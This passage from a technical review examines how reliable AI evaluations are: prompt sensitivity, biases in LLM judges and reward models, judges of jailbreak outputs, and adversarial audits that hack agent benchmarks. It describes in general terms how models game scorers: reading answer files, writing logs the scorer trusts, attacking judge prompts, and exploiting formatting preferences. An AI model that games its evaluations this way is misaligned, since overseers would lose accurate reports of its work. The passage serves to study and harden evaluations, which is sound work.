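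One of their own examples suggests another cause, that the rewriting spoiled some questions. A question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow has the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs", which is the name of his theory. The rewriting changed this to "Ladder of necessities", which might make a psychology student hesitate too. All eight models that scored at least 80% on the original questions lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points. We would expect such similar losses if the rewriting had spoiled a fixed share of the questions, but they could also occur if the models had memorised the original wording. Asking experts to answer the rewritten questions would help to separate these explanations.

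The results on SQuAD, a reading test, are easier to interpret because the rewriting left the answer in the passage unchanged. Swapping in synonyms still lowered most models' exact-match scores by 3 to 6 points.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the worked examples in the prompt. They tried 30 characters, including the newline, the comma and the question mark. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, about 25 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters still had a gap of 16 points. The gaps were smaller on ARC-Challenge, from 2 to 10 points.

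When the three small models are all tested with the same separator, Qwen2.5-7B ranks first with 25 of the 30 separators in Su and colleagues' full MMLU results, Gemma-2-9B with the other five, and Llama-3.1-8B with none. Their claim that changing the separator can put any model in the lead therefore holds only if each model can be tested with a different separator.

The setup itself also appears to have lowered the scores. Llama-3.1-8B reached 52% on MMLU with its best separator, but it scored 63% in Kostić and colleagues' tests with no examples. Su and colleagues scored the open models by likelihood, the method whose stability Hua and colleagues question. For GPT-4o, Su and colleagues had to use written answers, and they wrote their own parser after the standard one failed. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an at sign, though 28 of the 30 separators gave between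 61% and 79%. Few evaluators would separate examples with a question mark, so the full range reflects how models handle odd input more than the uncertainty in a published score.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made a wider set of changes, including typos, extra spaces, quotation marks around the prompt, added personas and paraphrases. They applied these to eight benchmarks and tested open-weight models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. An LLM judge checked samples of every type of change, and experts also checked the riskiest ones. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered question kept all the information needed to answer it.

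On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level change, such as a typo, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Quotation marks and other padding lowered those two models' scores by less than 2 points but Llama-3.1-8B's by nearly 22. Paraphrases hardly affected most models. A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though even a swap between two nearly tied models counts.

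Typos can lower a model's accuracy without any measurement error, because misspelled questions are harder to read. A buyer whose customers type carelessly would want to know how much accuracy falls. Typos are a distribution shift in the inputs, whereas the choice between two clean prompts is an arbitrary feature of the test.

Romanou and colleagues then divided the variance of individual right-or-wrong results into two parts:

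Var(result) = Var(each question's average result) + average of Var(result within a question)

The first part reflects how hard each question is for the model. The second part divided by the total is their brittleness score, which is the prompt's total index when the factors are the question and the prompt. The score was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. It also includes any randomness in the model's answers, because each test was run only once.

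The brittleness score measures how much of the variance in whether individual answers are correct occurs within questions as the prompt changes. A score of one half therefore doesn't mean that half of the variation in a benchmark score comes from the prompt. Suppose a model always answers 64% of questions correctly, always fails 4%, and is right half the time on the other 32%, depending on the prompt. Its accuracy is 80%, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The variance within questions is 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08, or half the total. But if the prompt's effects are independent from question to question, the score on a 1,000-question benchmark has a standard deviation of only 0.9 points across prompts. To find out how much the prompt moves the benchmark score, an evaluator needs the prompt's first-order index, which uses the average result under each prompt.

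This removes much of the apparent conflict with Hua and colleagues, since a model can give different answers to many questions and still have a stable average. The remaining disagreement is about large shifts in the average, like those in Parupudi's grid. An experiment could settle it by giving the model enough room to finish its answer under each prompt, saving the replies, and scoring every reply with a strict parser, a careful parser and an LLM judge. People would also label a sample. If the differences between prompts disappear under the human labels, the scorer caused them; otherwise, the prompt changed what the model answered. Hua and colleagues could not do this for their multiple-choice benchmarks, because likelihood scoring produces no reply to score again.

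Whether an unreadable answer counts as a mistake depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure scientific knowledge, a correct answer in the wrong format should count as correct. If another program will read the model's output, a format error is a real failure, and the evaluator should report it separately from wrong answers.

### Reporting a score with its setup

A reported score should come with the full test setup: the exact prompt, the labels and order of the options, any worked examples and the separator used between them, the limit on answer length, the scoring method, and the share of answers that the scorer could not read. Without that share, readers cannot tell whether a low score comes from a lack of knowledge or from answers in the wrong format.

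The report should also give a range over defensible setups. The evaluator should choose the setups before seeing any results and state how many there are, because adding setups can only widen the range. Grouping the setups also helps. For gemma4-31b, a range of 31% to 89% is much less useful than saying that it scored 74% to 89% with letter labels and no more than about 60% with digits, and that it dropped to ninth and tenth place when the options were not shown.

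For a ranking, the most useful figure is how often each pair of models changes places. These are some of the neighbouring pairs from Parupudi's reference ranking:

| Higher-ranked model | Lower-ranked model | Lead (points) | Configurations that reverse the order, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-12b | qwen3-14b | 0.1 | 21 |
| gemma4-31b | llama3.3-70b | 4.8 | 8 |
| qwen3-32b | qwen3-4b | 5.2 | 1 |
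| gemma4-e4b | llama3.1-8b | 5.8 | 8 |
| mixtral-8x7b | llama3.2-3b | 8.2 | 0 |

The 0.1-point lead amounts to about three questions, which is within sampling error. The three leads of 4.8 to 5.8 points are well outside sampling error, but two of them reverse in eight configurations and the other in only one. The size of a lead under one setup is therefore a poor guide to whether it will reverse under another.

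Evaluators who shorten a benchmark to save money should repeat this check on the shorter version. They usually keep the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones, and Parupudi found that these are slightly more sensitive to the configuration than the rest. With the 100 most discriminating questions, an average of 5.7 models came first under at least one configuration, compared with four on the full set. Most of the increase comes from using fewer questions, since 100 questions chosen at random gave an average of 5.1.

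## Testing whether judges and reward models score the right thing

The scorer should be tested separately, because a model can answer well under every prompt and still get the wrong mark. Scores should change when an answer's content changes, but not when only its form does. An evaluator can check both by editing answers and scoring them again. This takes little work, because whoever makes the edit already knows how it should affect the score. Both checks are necessary, because a scorer that gives every answer a 7 would pass the check on form but be useless.

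### Constant and empty answers

The simplest test replaces the model with a single fixed answer to every question. Because the answer ignores the question, any high score is a scoring error. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tried this on three benchmarks that use LLM judges. One constant answer, designed to fool the judge, achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, even though that benchmark adjusts for length. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

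These 2024 results come from a deliberate attack, so they don't show how much undeserved credit an honest model would get. But an evaluator can still run the same test on any new scorer with stock responses, such as a blank answer, a polite refusal, the question repeated back, or a good answer to some other question. Submitting blank answers before training would probably have exposed the judge that accepted empty answers in the repeated training runs described earlier.

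Constant answers also give a baseline for interpreting other scores. If a model that refuses everything gets 95% on a safety benchmark, we learn very little about another model from its score of 96%.

### Rewording what a reward model reads

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) edits the prompts and answer pairs in RewardBench, the reward-model benchmark mentioned earlier, in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some edits put the text into a fixed template, for example by surrounding it with quotation marks. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases, or a translation into Spanish and back. The rest target code, mathematics or safety. Adding quotation marks might fairly lower an answer's score for style, so Wu and colleagues edited both answers and counted only changes in which one scored higher.

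In a test of ten of the highest-scoring reward models on RewardBench, editing the test items lowered accuracy across models of every size and type, in many cases below the 50% expected from guessing. The edits also changed the rankings. Of the seven reward models that output a score directly, the one with the highest accuracy on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

In every RewardBench mathematics item, the right solution puts its final answer in a typeset box and the wrong solution puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. The mathematics had not changed, so for the reward model that fell to 73%, the format must have determined which solution scored higher on at least 22% of the items. An ordinary accuracy test on RewardBench could not have revealed this, because the right solution always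 had the boxed answer.

Some of the edits are deliberately misleading, and the paraphrases are not guaranteed to preserve the meaning, which was also a problem for the synonym tests in the last section. The swapped formats do not have this problem.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to resist rewording. For each answer in the training data, they added a paraphrase and minimized

(score − label)² + 10 × (score − paraphrase's score)²

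The table gives accuracy on the original items, then on the edited ones.

| Category | Standard training | Training with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Training with paraphrases makes the drop in accuracy on edited items smaller in every category, but partly because the new reward model starts from lower accuracy on the original items. On safety, it is worse on both the original and the edited items, even though its drop shrank from 9.2 points to 5.8. An evaluator should therefore report accuracy after editing as well as the size of the drop. In the other three categories, accuracy on the edited items rose by 3 to 4 points, although paraphrases were the only kind of edit used in training and most of the test edits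 were of other kinds.

Wu and colleagues used the new reward model to pick the best of 64 answers and, separately, to choose training data. A judge preferred the results to those from the standard reward model in up to 59% of cases. The judge was the same Llama model that had written the paraphrases, so its preferences may partly reflect its own style. Later work on training methods, such as *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), has used these edits to compare reward models.

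### How much an apology is worth

A flipped verdict shows that a surface feature affects a scorer, but the number of flips can greatly exaggerate the size of the effect. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 LLM judges of safety on 2,303 pairs of answers to sensitive prompts. In one test, each judge compared an answer with the same answer preceded by an apology. The two are equally safe, so the correct verdict is a tie, but nine of the judges clearly favoured the version with the apology. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, that version's wins minus its losses came to up to 98% of all comparisons.

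That number could come from a very small preference for apologies. The two answers differ in nothing else, so a judge that gave an apology a bonus of a hundredth of a point would choose the apologetic copy every time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also ran a test closer to ordinary use, in which they added the apology to all of one model's answers and measured the change in its win rate against another model. The largest change was 15 percentage points, again for GPT-4 Turbo, and the change was 10 points or more for five of the 11 judges.

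A shift of 15 points is enough to reverse a comparison, since a model that wins 45% of the time would appear to win 60%. Swapping the order in which a judge read the two answers had a larger effect, up to 29 points. Lengthening an answer without changing its meaning moved win rates by less than 2.5 points, although many researchers expect judges to favour longer answers. The judges in this study are now old, and a current judge may have different biases, but an evaluator can repeat the order and length tests on it without new human labels.

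Judges need these tests even when they agree with people. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most of the safe answers in a validation set contain an apology, a judge that only checks for apologies will agree with the human labels. In their experiments, larger models agreed with people more often than smaller ones from the same family, but they were not consistently more robust.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

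Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turned controlled edits into an alarm for use during training. The Evaluator Stress Test takes an answer and makes five versions with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. It also makes five versions with edited content, and the judge scores them all. The test then computes two sensitivities:

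format sensitivity = original score − average score of the reformatted versions

content sensitivity = original score − average score of the content-edited versions

It combines them into one number:

G = format sensitivity / (format sensitivity + content sensitivity + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The test flags an answer if G is above 0.6, a threshold that Akter and colleagues chose using human labels. Suppose a judge gives an answer 8.2, its reformatted versions 7.6 on average and its content-edited versions 8.0. The sensitivities are 0.6 and 0.2, so G is 0.75 and the test flags the answer.

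An edit that changes a text's meaning could cause a false alarm, so the edited versions go through automatic checks. A program must rate the original and the edited text as similar in meaning, and a language model must find that each implies the other. About 94% of format edits and 92% of content edits pass. In a sample, people agreed that 87% of the edited versions were equivalent to the originals. The false-alarm rate rises from 6.2% to 18.3% on format edits that fail the checks.

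The checks also expose a flaw in the design. A content edit is supposed to change the answer's quality, but Akter and colleagues produce it by paraphrasing the answer or extracting its key information, and they require it to keep the same meaning. A sound judge would hardly react to a paraphrase, so both its sensitivities would be close to zero and G would depend mostly on noise. A better content edit would damage the answer in a known way, such as by changing a figure or deleting a step, so that a sound judge would have to lower the score.

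The formula can also give values of G outside the range of 0 to 1 that Akter and colleagues state, because either sensitivity can be negative. Their example of a gamed answer has a format sensitivity of 0.31 and a content sensitivity of −0.12, which gives a G of about 1.6. The test still flags this answer, but if the content sensitivity had been −0.40, G would have been about −3.4 and the test would have missed it. Setting negative sensitivities to zero before dividing would fix this.

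Akter and colleagues also state a theorem that, ignoring errors in the edits, if an answer has G above 0.6, the judge's score exceeds the answer's true score by at least 1.5 times the content sensitivity. The proof works only if the judge does not underrate the reformatted versions, which the theorem does not assume. Suppose people would give an answer 8 in any format, while the judge gives it 6, its reformatted versions 5 and its content-edited versions 5.8. G is then 0.83, and the theorem implies that the judge overrates the answer by at least 0.3, but the judge actually underrates it by 2. A high G is evidence that format raised the score, but the score can still be too low.

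### What the reported detection rates measure

The paper's headline result for reinforcement learning is a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 episodes (complete attempts at a game or task) that experts had labelled. Precision is the share of flagged episodes that involved reward hacking, and recall is the share of reward hacking that was flagged. This result is not evidence about the Evaluator Stress Test, because it comes from a set of six detectors, none of which edits anything and scores it again. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same percentages for the same detectors. Two of the detectors compare the training reward with the true objective, which an evaluator usually cannot observe.

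The language-model experiments do include it. Akter and colleagues trained models against a fixed judge, either GPT-4 or a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and had people label 1,200 pairs of answers from four tasks. The abstract gives a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%. These cannot be averages, because they match the results for summarization with GPT-4 as the judge, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge in the main results. Other tables give an overall precision of 71.7% and recall of 75.2%, which fit the individual results much better.

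These figures are for the Evaluator Stress Test combined with two other detectors. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, and the other looks for right answers with invalid reasoning. Without the Evaluator Stress Test, precision falls to 68.1% and recall to 70.8%. About 205 of the 1,200 cases involved gaming, so the drop in recall means roughly nine more missed cases. That is a real contribution if it holds up, but a difference this small is hard to establish with this much data.

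On its own, the test caught 76% of cases in which the model had exploited the judge's formatting preferences, which is the problem the test was designed to detect. It caught only 12% to 18% of confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations, because reformatting a response, such as by turning a paragraph into bullet points, doesn't remove them. When Akter and colleagues trained models to evade the test, its precision and recall each fell by 8 to 10 points.

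The correlation tracker caught 67% to 71% of the cases that formatting edits miss. On summarization, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten training checkpoints, and the tracker flagged the drop at the fourth. Computing this correlation requires collecting human scores, although Akter and colleagues describe their system as needing no new human labels after an initial calibration.

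### Judges on answers from attacked models

Human labels are most useful when they come from the conditions in which people will rely on the judge. Safety researchers often use LLM judges to count how many attacks on a model succeed, but developers usually validate those judges on more ordinary answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines three shifts between the two settings: attacks can produce distorted text, different models write in different styles, and some topics are harder to judge.

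The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. A judge called StrongREJECT scored the answers, and people labelled some of those it flagged as harmful. The labels run from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or above as harmful. Labellers assessed whether the model had complied, regardless of whether its instructions would work. The researchers checked 90 labels from an outside labelling service and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

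The paper gives the total number of labelled answers as 6,442 in one place and 6,642 in others. The second figure is right, because the researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and the outside service labelled 4,272. The paper also swaps two percentages, describing 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. It reports fewer answers at each higher level of harm, which confirms that most were harmless. By the human standard, then, StrongREJECT was wrong about 78% of the labelled answers it had flagged.

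The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was only slightly higher, at 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. For requests sent without disguise, one judge correctly classified 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an attack's effect on a judge, measured with one model, will be the same with another.

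A poor threshold could explain low accuracy, so the researchers also computed the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. For the judge JailJudge on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. Answers from Qwen-3-32B, the largest of the four attacked models, tended to be easier to judge, so this range should not be generalized to all judges and models.

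Accuracy also varied by request. Keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best raised average accuracy to 70%, and the researchers released these as a benchmark called ReliableBench. The improvement looks larger than it would be on new answers, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. The selection also changes what the benchmark covers. If judges struggle with subtle propaganda, a benchmark that leaves it out will give more reliable scores but won't test how models handle it.

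### What happens when people label only flagged answers

The main limit of this audit is that people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. Some attacks made up to 10,000 tries per request, nearly all of which failed, so labelling every answer would have wasted the budget on thousands of obvious refusals. But as a result, every harmless answer in the audit is one that StrongREJECT misjudged, and these answers are likely to be difficult for other judges too.

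This selection can make a good judge look like a coin flip. Suppose attacks produce 10,000 answers, and judges A and B each classify 90% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones correctly. Their mistakes overlap heavily, as in this invented example:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 500 | 9,500 |
| Flagged by judge A | 450 | 950 |
| Flagged by judge B | 450 | 950 |
| Flagged by both | 423 | 760 |

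If people label only the answers that judge A flagged, they will find that judge B flags 423 of the 450 harmful ones (94%) but clears only 190 of the 950 harmless ones (20%). Its accuracy is 57% on a sample with equal numbers of each, compared with 90% on a balanced sample drawn from all the answers.

The paper's conclusion that judges perform close to chance in adversarial settings is therefore too broad. The near-chance results describe a difficult subset, and we cannot infer from the audit how accurate the judges are on all answers from attacked models. The large share of false flags is better supported, because attack studies count flagged answers as successes, but it applies only to StrongREJECT on the labelled mixture of attacks and models. The share may be very different for other judges, or for StrongREJECT in another study.

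### Panels of judges

A common response to unreliable judges is to use several and take a majority vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, so the two extra judges add cost without improving accuracy.

Opposite biases help even more than independent ones. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a panel of three judges, including one that favoured the first answer and another with a similar preference for the second. The panel was much less sensitive to surface features than its individual members tended to be, but apologies and position still affected it. Two of the three judges favoured apologies, so a majority vote couldn't cancel that bias. The researchers chose the judges using biases they had already measured, so the gain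 might be smaller on new data.

Agreement among judges is a poor sign that they are right. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked several language models whether a summary was supported by its source article. Two of the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Yet all the language models matched the human labels in only 70% to 74% of cases, and an older model trained specifically for the task correlated better with human judgments.

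If each judge matches the human labels 72% of the time and their errors are independent, both would be right 52% of the time and both wrong 8% of the time, so they would agree 60% of the time. To agree 89% of the time, they must both be right about 66% of the time and both wrong about 22% of the time. Some of those shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, given how often the raters disagreed, so 22% is probably an overestimate. But a panel that treated agreement between these two judges as confirmation would still accept most of their mistakes.

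*A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same problem with safety judges. It measured agreement with a score that is 1 when the judges are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. For four judges, a vote of three to one scores only 0.19. On several requests, the judges were close to unanimous and usually wrong. Three judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that all the other judges had misjudged. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy would not have dropped. Some of the overlap in errors probably comes from how the data was selected, since every harmless answer in it had already fooled StrongREJECT.

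A panel can still help an evaluator decide which answers humans should label. Answers on which the judges disagree are obvious candidates, but humans should also label some on which the judges are unanimous, since that is the only way to find errors that all the judges share.

### False flags over many tries

Attack studies usually count a request as a success if the judge flags any of the model's answers to it. Small error rates then add up quickly. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless answers, and each answer is an independent chance of a mistake. The probability of at least one false flag in n tries is

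1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.1%, the results are:

| Tries (n) | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false flag | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |

If an attacker has 10,000 tries at each request, a judge that is right about 99.9% of harmless answers will make a perfectly safe model appear to fail on nearly every request. To keep the chance of a false flag on a given request below 5%, the judge could make no more than about one mistake in 195,000 harmless answers. Ordinary validation cannot establish an error rate that low. Even a judge with an error rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on a sample of 1,000 harmless answers.

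The independence assumption makes these figures a worst case for a given average error rate. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers to 1% of requests and makes no mistakes on the rest. The average rate is still 0.1%, but after 10,000 tries at each request, only 1% of requests have a false flag. Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes, so an evaluator needs to measure both how common false flags are and how they are spread across requests.

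The best-of-n attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* tries a request many times with random changes. In one comparison, it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful once the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. This correction is right when each request has one flagged answer. With several flagged answers, the chance that at least one is harmful is higher. If the judge's precision is 22%, that chance is 92% for ten independent flagged answers.

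The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. This helps, but ten flags on the same request may all have the same cause. If the model never complies with a request, every flag is false. A person can check whether the flags are correct by reading the flagged answers, which takes far fewer labels than checking every answer.

### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

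When each request gets a single try, an evaluator can correct the overall failure rate if two properties of the judge are known. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it clears. If the true failure rate is p, the judge flags real failures at a rate of p × sensitivity and acceptable answers at a rate of (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). Adding the two and solving for p gives

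p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 flags 40% of a model's answers as failures. The true failure rate is (0.4 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. More than half of the flagged answers were not failures.

The correction depends heavily on both properties, which usually come from an earlier validation set. They can change if the tested model writes in a different style or an attack distorts its answers. The table shows the corrected rate for other values of these properties when the observed rate is still 40%.

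| Sensitivity | Specificity | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −25% (impossible) |

An evaluator who gets a negative result can at least tell that the assumed values are wrong. The other errors are not apparent from the result, and they can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose the judge flags 40% of model A's answers and 35% of model B's, with a sensitivity of 0.9 for both. If its specificity is 0.7 on A's answers but 0.8 on B's, the true failure rates are 17% for A and 21% for B. Applying 0.7 to both would put B's rate at only 8%, so B would appear to fail half as often as A when it actually fails more often.

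Multiplying by precision, as in the audit of attacks, can also give wrong results, but for different reasons. In the example with a true rate of 17%, precision is 37.5% and the corrected rate is 15%, which is slightly too low because the method ignores failures that the judge missed. Precision also changes with the failure rate, even if the judge behaves the same way. If half of the answers were real failures, the same judge would have a precision of 75%. A precision measured on one attack therefore does not apply to another attack with a different success rate.

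The safest approach is to label a random sample of answers from the evaluation itself, including some that the judge did not flag. Suppose the judge has scored 1,000 answers and flagged 400, and people label 100 of the flagged answers and 100 of the others. If about 37.5% of the flagged sample and 2.8% of the unflagged sample are real failures, the estimate is

0.4 × 37.5% + 0.6 × 2.8% ≈ 17%

with a 95% margin of about 4 points. Using the same 200 labels to measure sensitivity and specificity on a separate validation set, 100 for each, would give a margin of about 14 points, and only if neither property had shifted. Sampling from the evaluation itself removes that condition, because the labels come from the same model, attack and topics as the score.

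## Attacking a benchmark before it is released

In an adversarial audit, someone tries, before a benchmark is in use, to score highly on it without doing the tasks. A random sample of a model's answers shows how the scorer treats ordinary work, but it is unlikely to include a deliberate attempt to fool the scorer. The audit works because a score is easy to check. If a run that solved nothing gets full marks, the pipeline is certainly at fault, whereas reading the benchmark's code may leave an auditor unsure whether an odd design choice matters.

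In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated the search with a tool called BenchJack. The tool directs a coding agent (a language model that can read files and run programs) to attack agent benchmarks, which test models on tasks such as repairing software or using a website.

### How BenchJack works

BenchJack first maps the evaluation pipeline. Its agent finds the program that starts an evaluation, the code that scores it, the task files and the environment the model works in. It then marks every point where something the model controls, such as a file, a log or a written answer, reaches the scorer.

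Next, the agent checks the pipeline for eight kinds of flaw, with help from ordinary programs that search code for risky patterns. It records where each suspected flaw is, how serious it looks and which tasks it affects. BenchJack labels these findings unverified.

The last stage is a demonstration that the flaws matter. The agent writes an exploit, runs the benchmark with it and revises it until it works on as many tasks as possible. It then checks the exploit against rules that keep it realistic:

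- The evaluation must start through the benchmark's official program, with the usual agent software or a minimal substitute.
- Nothing in the benchmark may change before the evaluation starts.
- The exploit may use only information that a model could see and actions that a model could take during a run.
- It may not rely on memorised answers or on a mistake by the person running the evaluation.

Without such rules the demonstration would be worthless, since anyone who controls the harness can produce any score they like.

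The table gives a general example of each kind of flaw. The last column counts the benchmarks, out of the ten that Wang and colleagues audited, where that flaw was a main reason the exploit worked. Four benchmarks are counted under two kinds of flaw.

| Flaw | General example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The tests run in the environment where the model worked, so files it left there can affect them | 4 |
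| Answers within reach | The model can open the file that holds the reference answers | 2 |
| Running the model's text as code | The scorer executes an answer that it should only read | 2 |
| Unprotected judge prompt | The harness pastes the answer into an LLM judge's prompt with nothing to separate it from the instructions | 0 |
| Weak text matching | The scorer accepts any answer containing the right word, even a long list of guesses | 1 |
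| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer crashes on a malformed answer, and the harness doesn't count the crash as a failure | 1 |
| Trusting the model's output | The scorer takes the result from a log that the model could have written | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The model has administrator rights or internet access that the task doesn't need | 0 |

The categories overlap. For example, Wang and colleagues list SWE-bench Verified under trusted output in their results but use it elsewhere to illustrate poor isolation. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own, but they make the other flaws easier to exploit.

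BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks, which together contain about 8,600 tasks. On nine of them, the exploit scored nearly 100% without solving any tasks. The exploit for AgentBench scored below 90% because the benchmark's tasks are too varied for one exploit to cover. The scan also listed 219 flaws, most of which affect either one task or every task in a benchmark. That total is a poor guide to how far a score can be inflated, because one flaw in a shared environment can inflate it more than dozens of bugs in single tasks.

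The near-perfect scores need qualification. If a benchmark is expensive to run, BenchJack may try the exploit on as few as five to ten tasks, so a rate near 100% can be partly extrapolated. Where the benchmark has working agent software, the exploit also replaces the language model with a script that returns prepared replies. For WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, Wang and colleagues describe an exploit in which the script answers requests from both the agent and the LLM judge. This seems to stretch the rules, because a real model could do that only if the evaluator had also chosen it as the judge.

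### What "fully patched" means

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round of repairs, almost all the original exploits stopped working, so rerunning them would have made the repairs look successful. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions from scratch, the share of hackable tasks (those that give full credit for work not done) had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable.

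Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the original design. If the model's code and the scorer run in the same process, an attacker can usually get around a patch, so the builders need to separate the two.

They continued for three rounds with the four benchmarks that had responded well to repair. The share of hackable tasks fell below 10% on all four and reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Other benchmarks may not improve as much, because these four were selected for their earlier improvement.

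"Fully patched" here means that BenchJack could no longer build a working exploit. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and may have missed the same flaws, so a repair also needs testing with a different attacker. It needs testing with honest solutions too, because a scorer that rejected every answer would count as fully patched.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. In their loop, a hacker tries to pass without solving the task, a fixer patches the scorer, and a solver checks that a legitimate solution still passes. A small model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the hacker and the fixer. The researchers then tested the repairs with two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

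The table shows results for KernelBench, which tests how well models write fast programs for graphics processors. In the full loop, the hacker could read the scorer's code and tasks could share repairs. The basic loop allowed neither.

| Version of the scorer | Gemini attacks that succeed | Claude attacks that succeed | Honest Gemini solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 61% | 98% |
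| After the basic loop | 20% | 61% | 98% |
| After the full loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After the full loop and a further repair | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The basic loop stopped after two rounds because its hacker could not find any more exploits. The benchmark then met BenchJack's criterion for being fully patched, but Claude's attacks still worked exactly as often as before.

The full loop blocked every attack in the test, but its final version also rejected every honest solution. To save money, Zhong and colleagues used a stored reference solution as the solver on this benchmark. That solution did not use the programming method recommended in the task instructions, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that method. A further automatic repair, using examples of rejected honest solutions, solved the problem. The paper's claim that the loop preserves the solver's pass rate holds only after this repair.

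The zeros are also weaker evidence than they appear. Zhong and colleagues collected the attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version, so the attackers had no chance to adapt. BenchJack's first round of repairs looked just as effective until BenchJack attacked again.

The loop used a language model as the solver on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where models work through a command line. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at exploiting the tasks without hints fell from 39% to 17%. When it was told about published exploits, the rate fell from 50% to 39%, but honest solutions also fell by 11 points, from 76% to 65%. On one debugging task, the fixer added a check that also rejected some valid changes to the program.

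Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) improved on this in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They first moved scoring to a separate environment that receives only the files it needs. Then they ran the loop, accepting a patch only if known correct solutions still passed and a model could solve the task again from scratch. On Terminal-Bench, the loop used GPT-5.6-Luna, which is weaker than the models that later tested the repairs. The table gives the success rates of attempts by Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks.

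| Attempt | Original | Separate scoring | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack after reading the scorer's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

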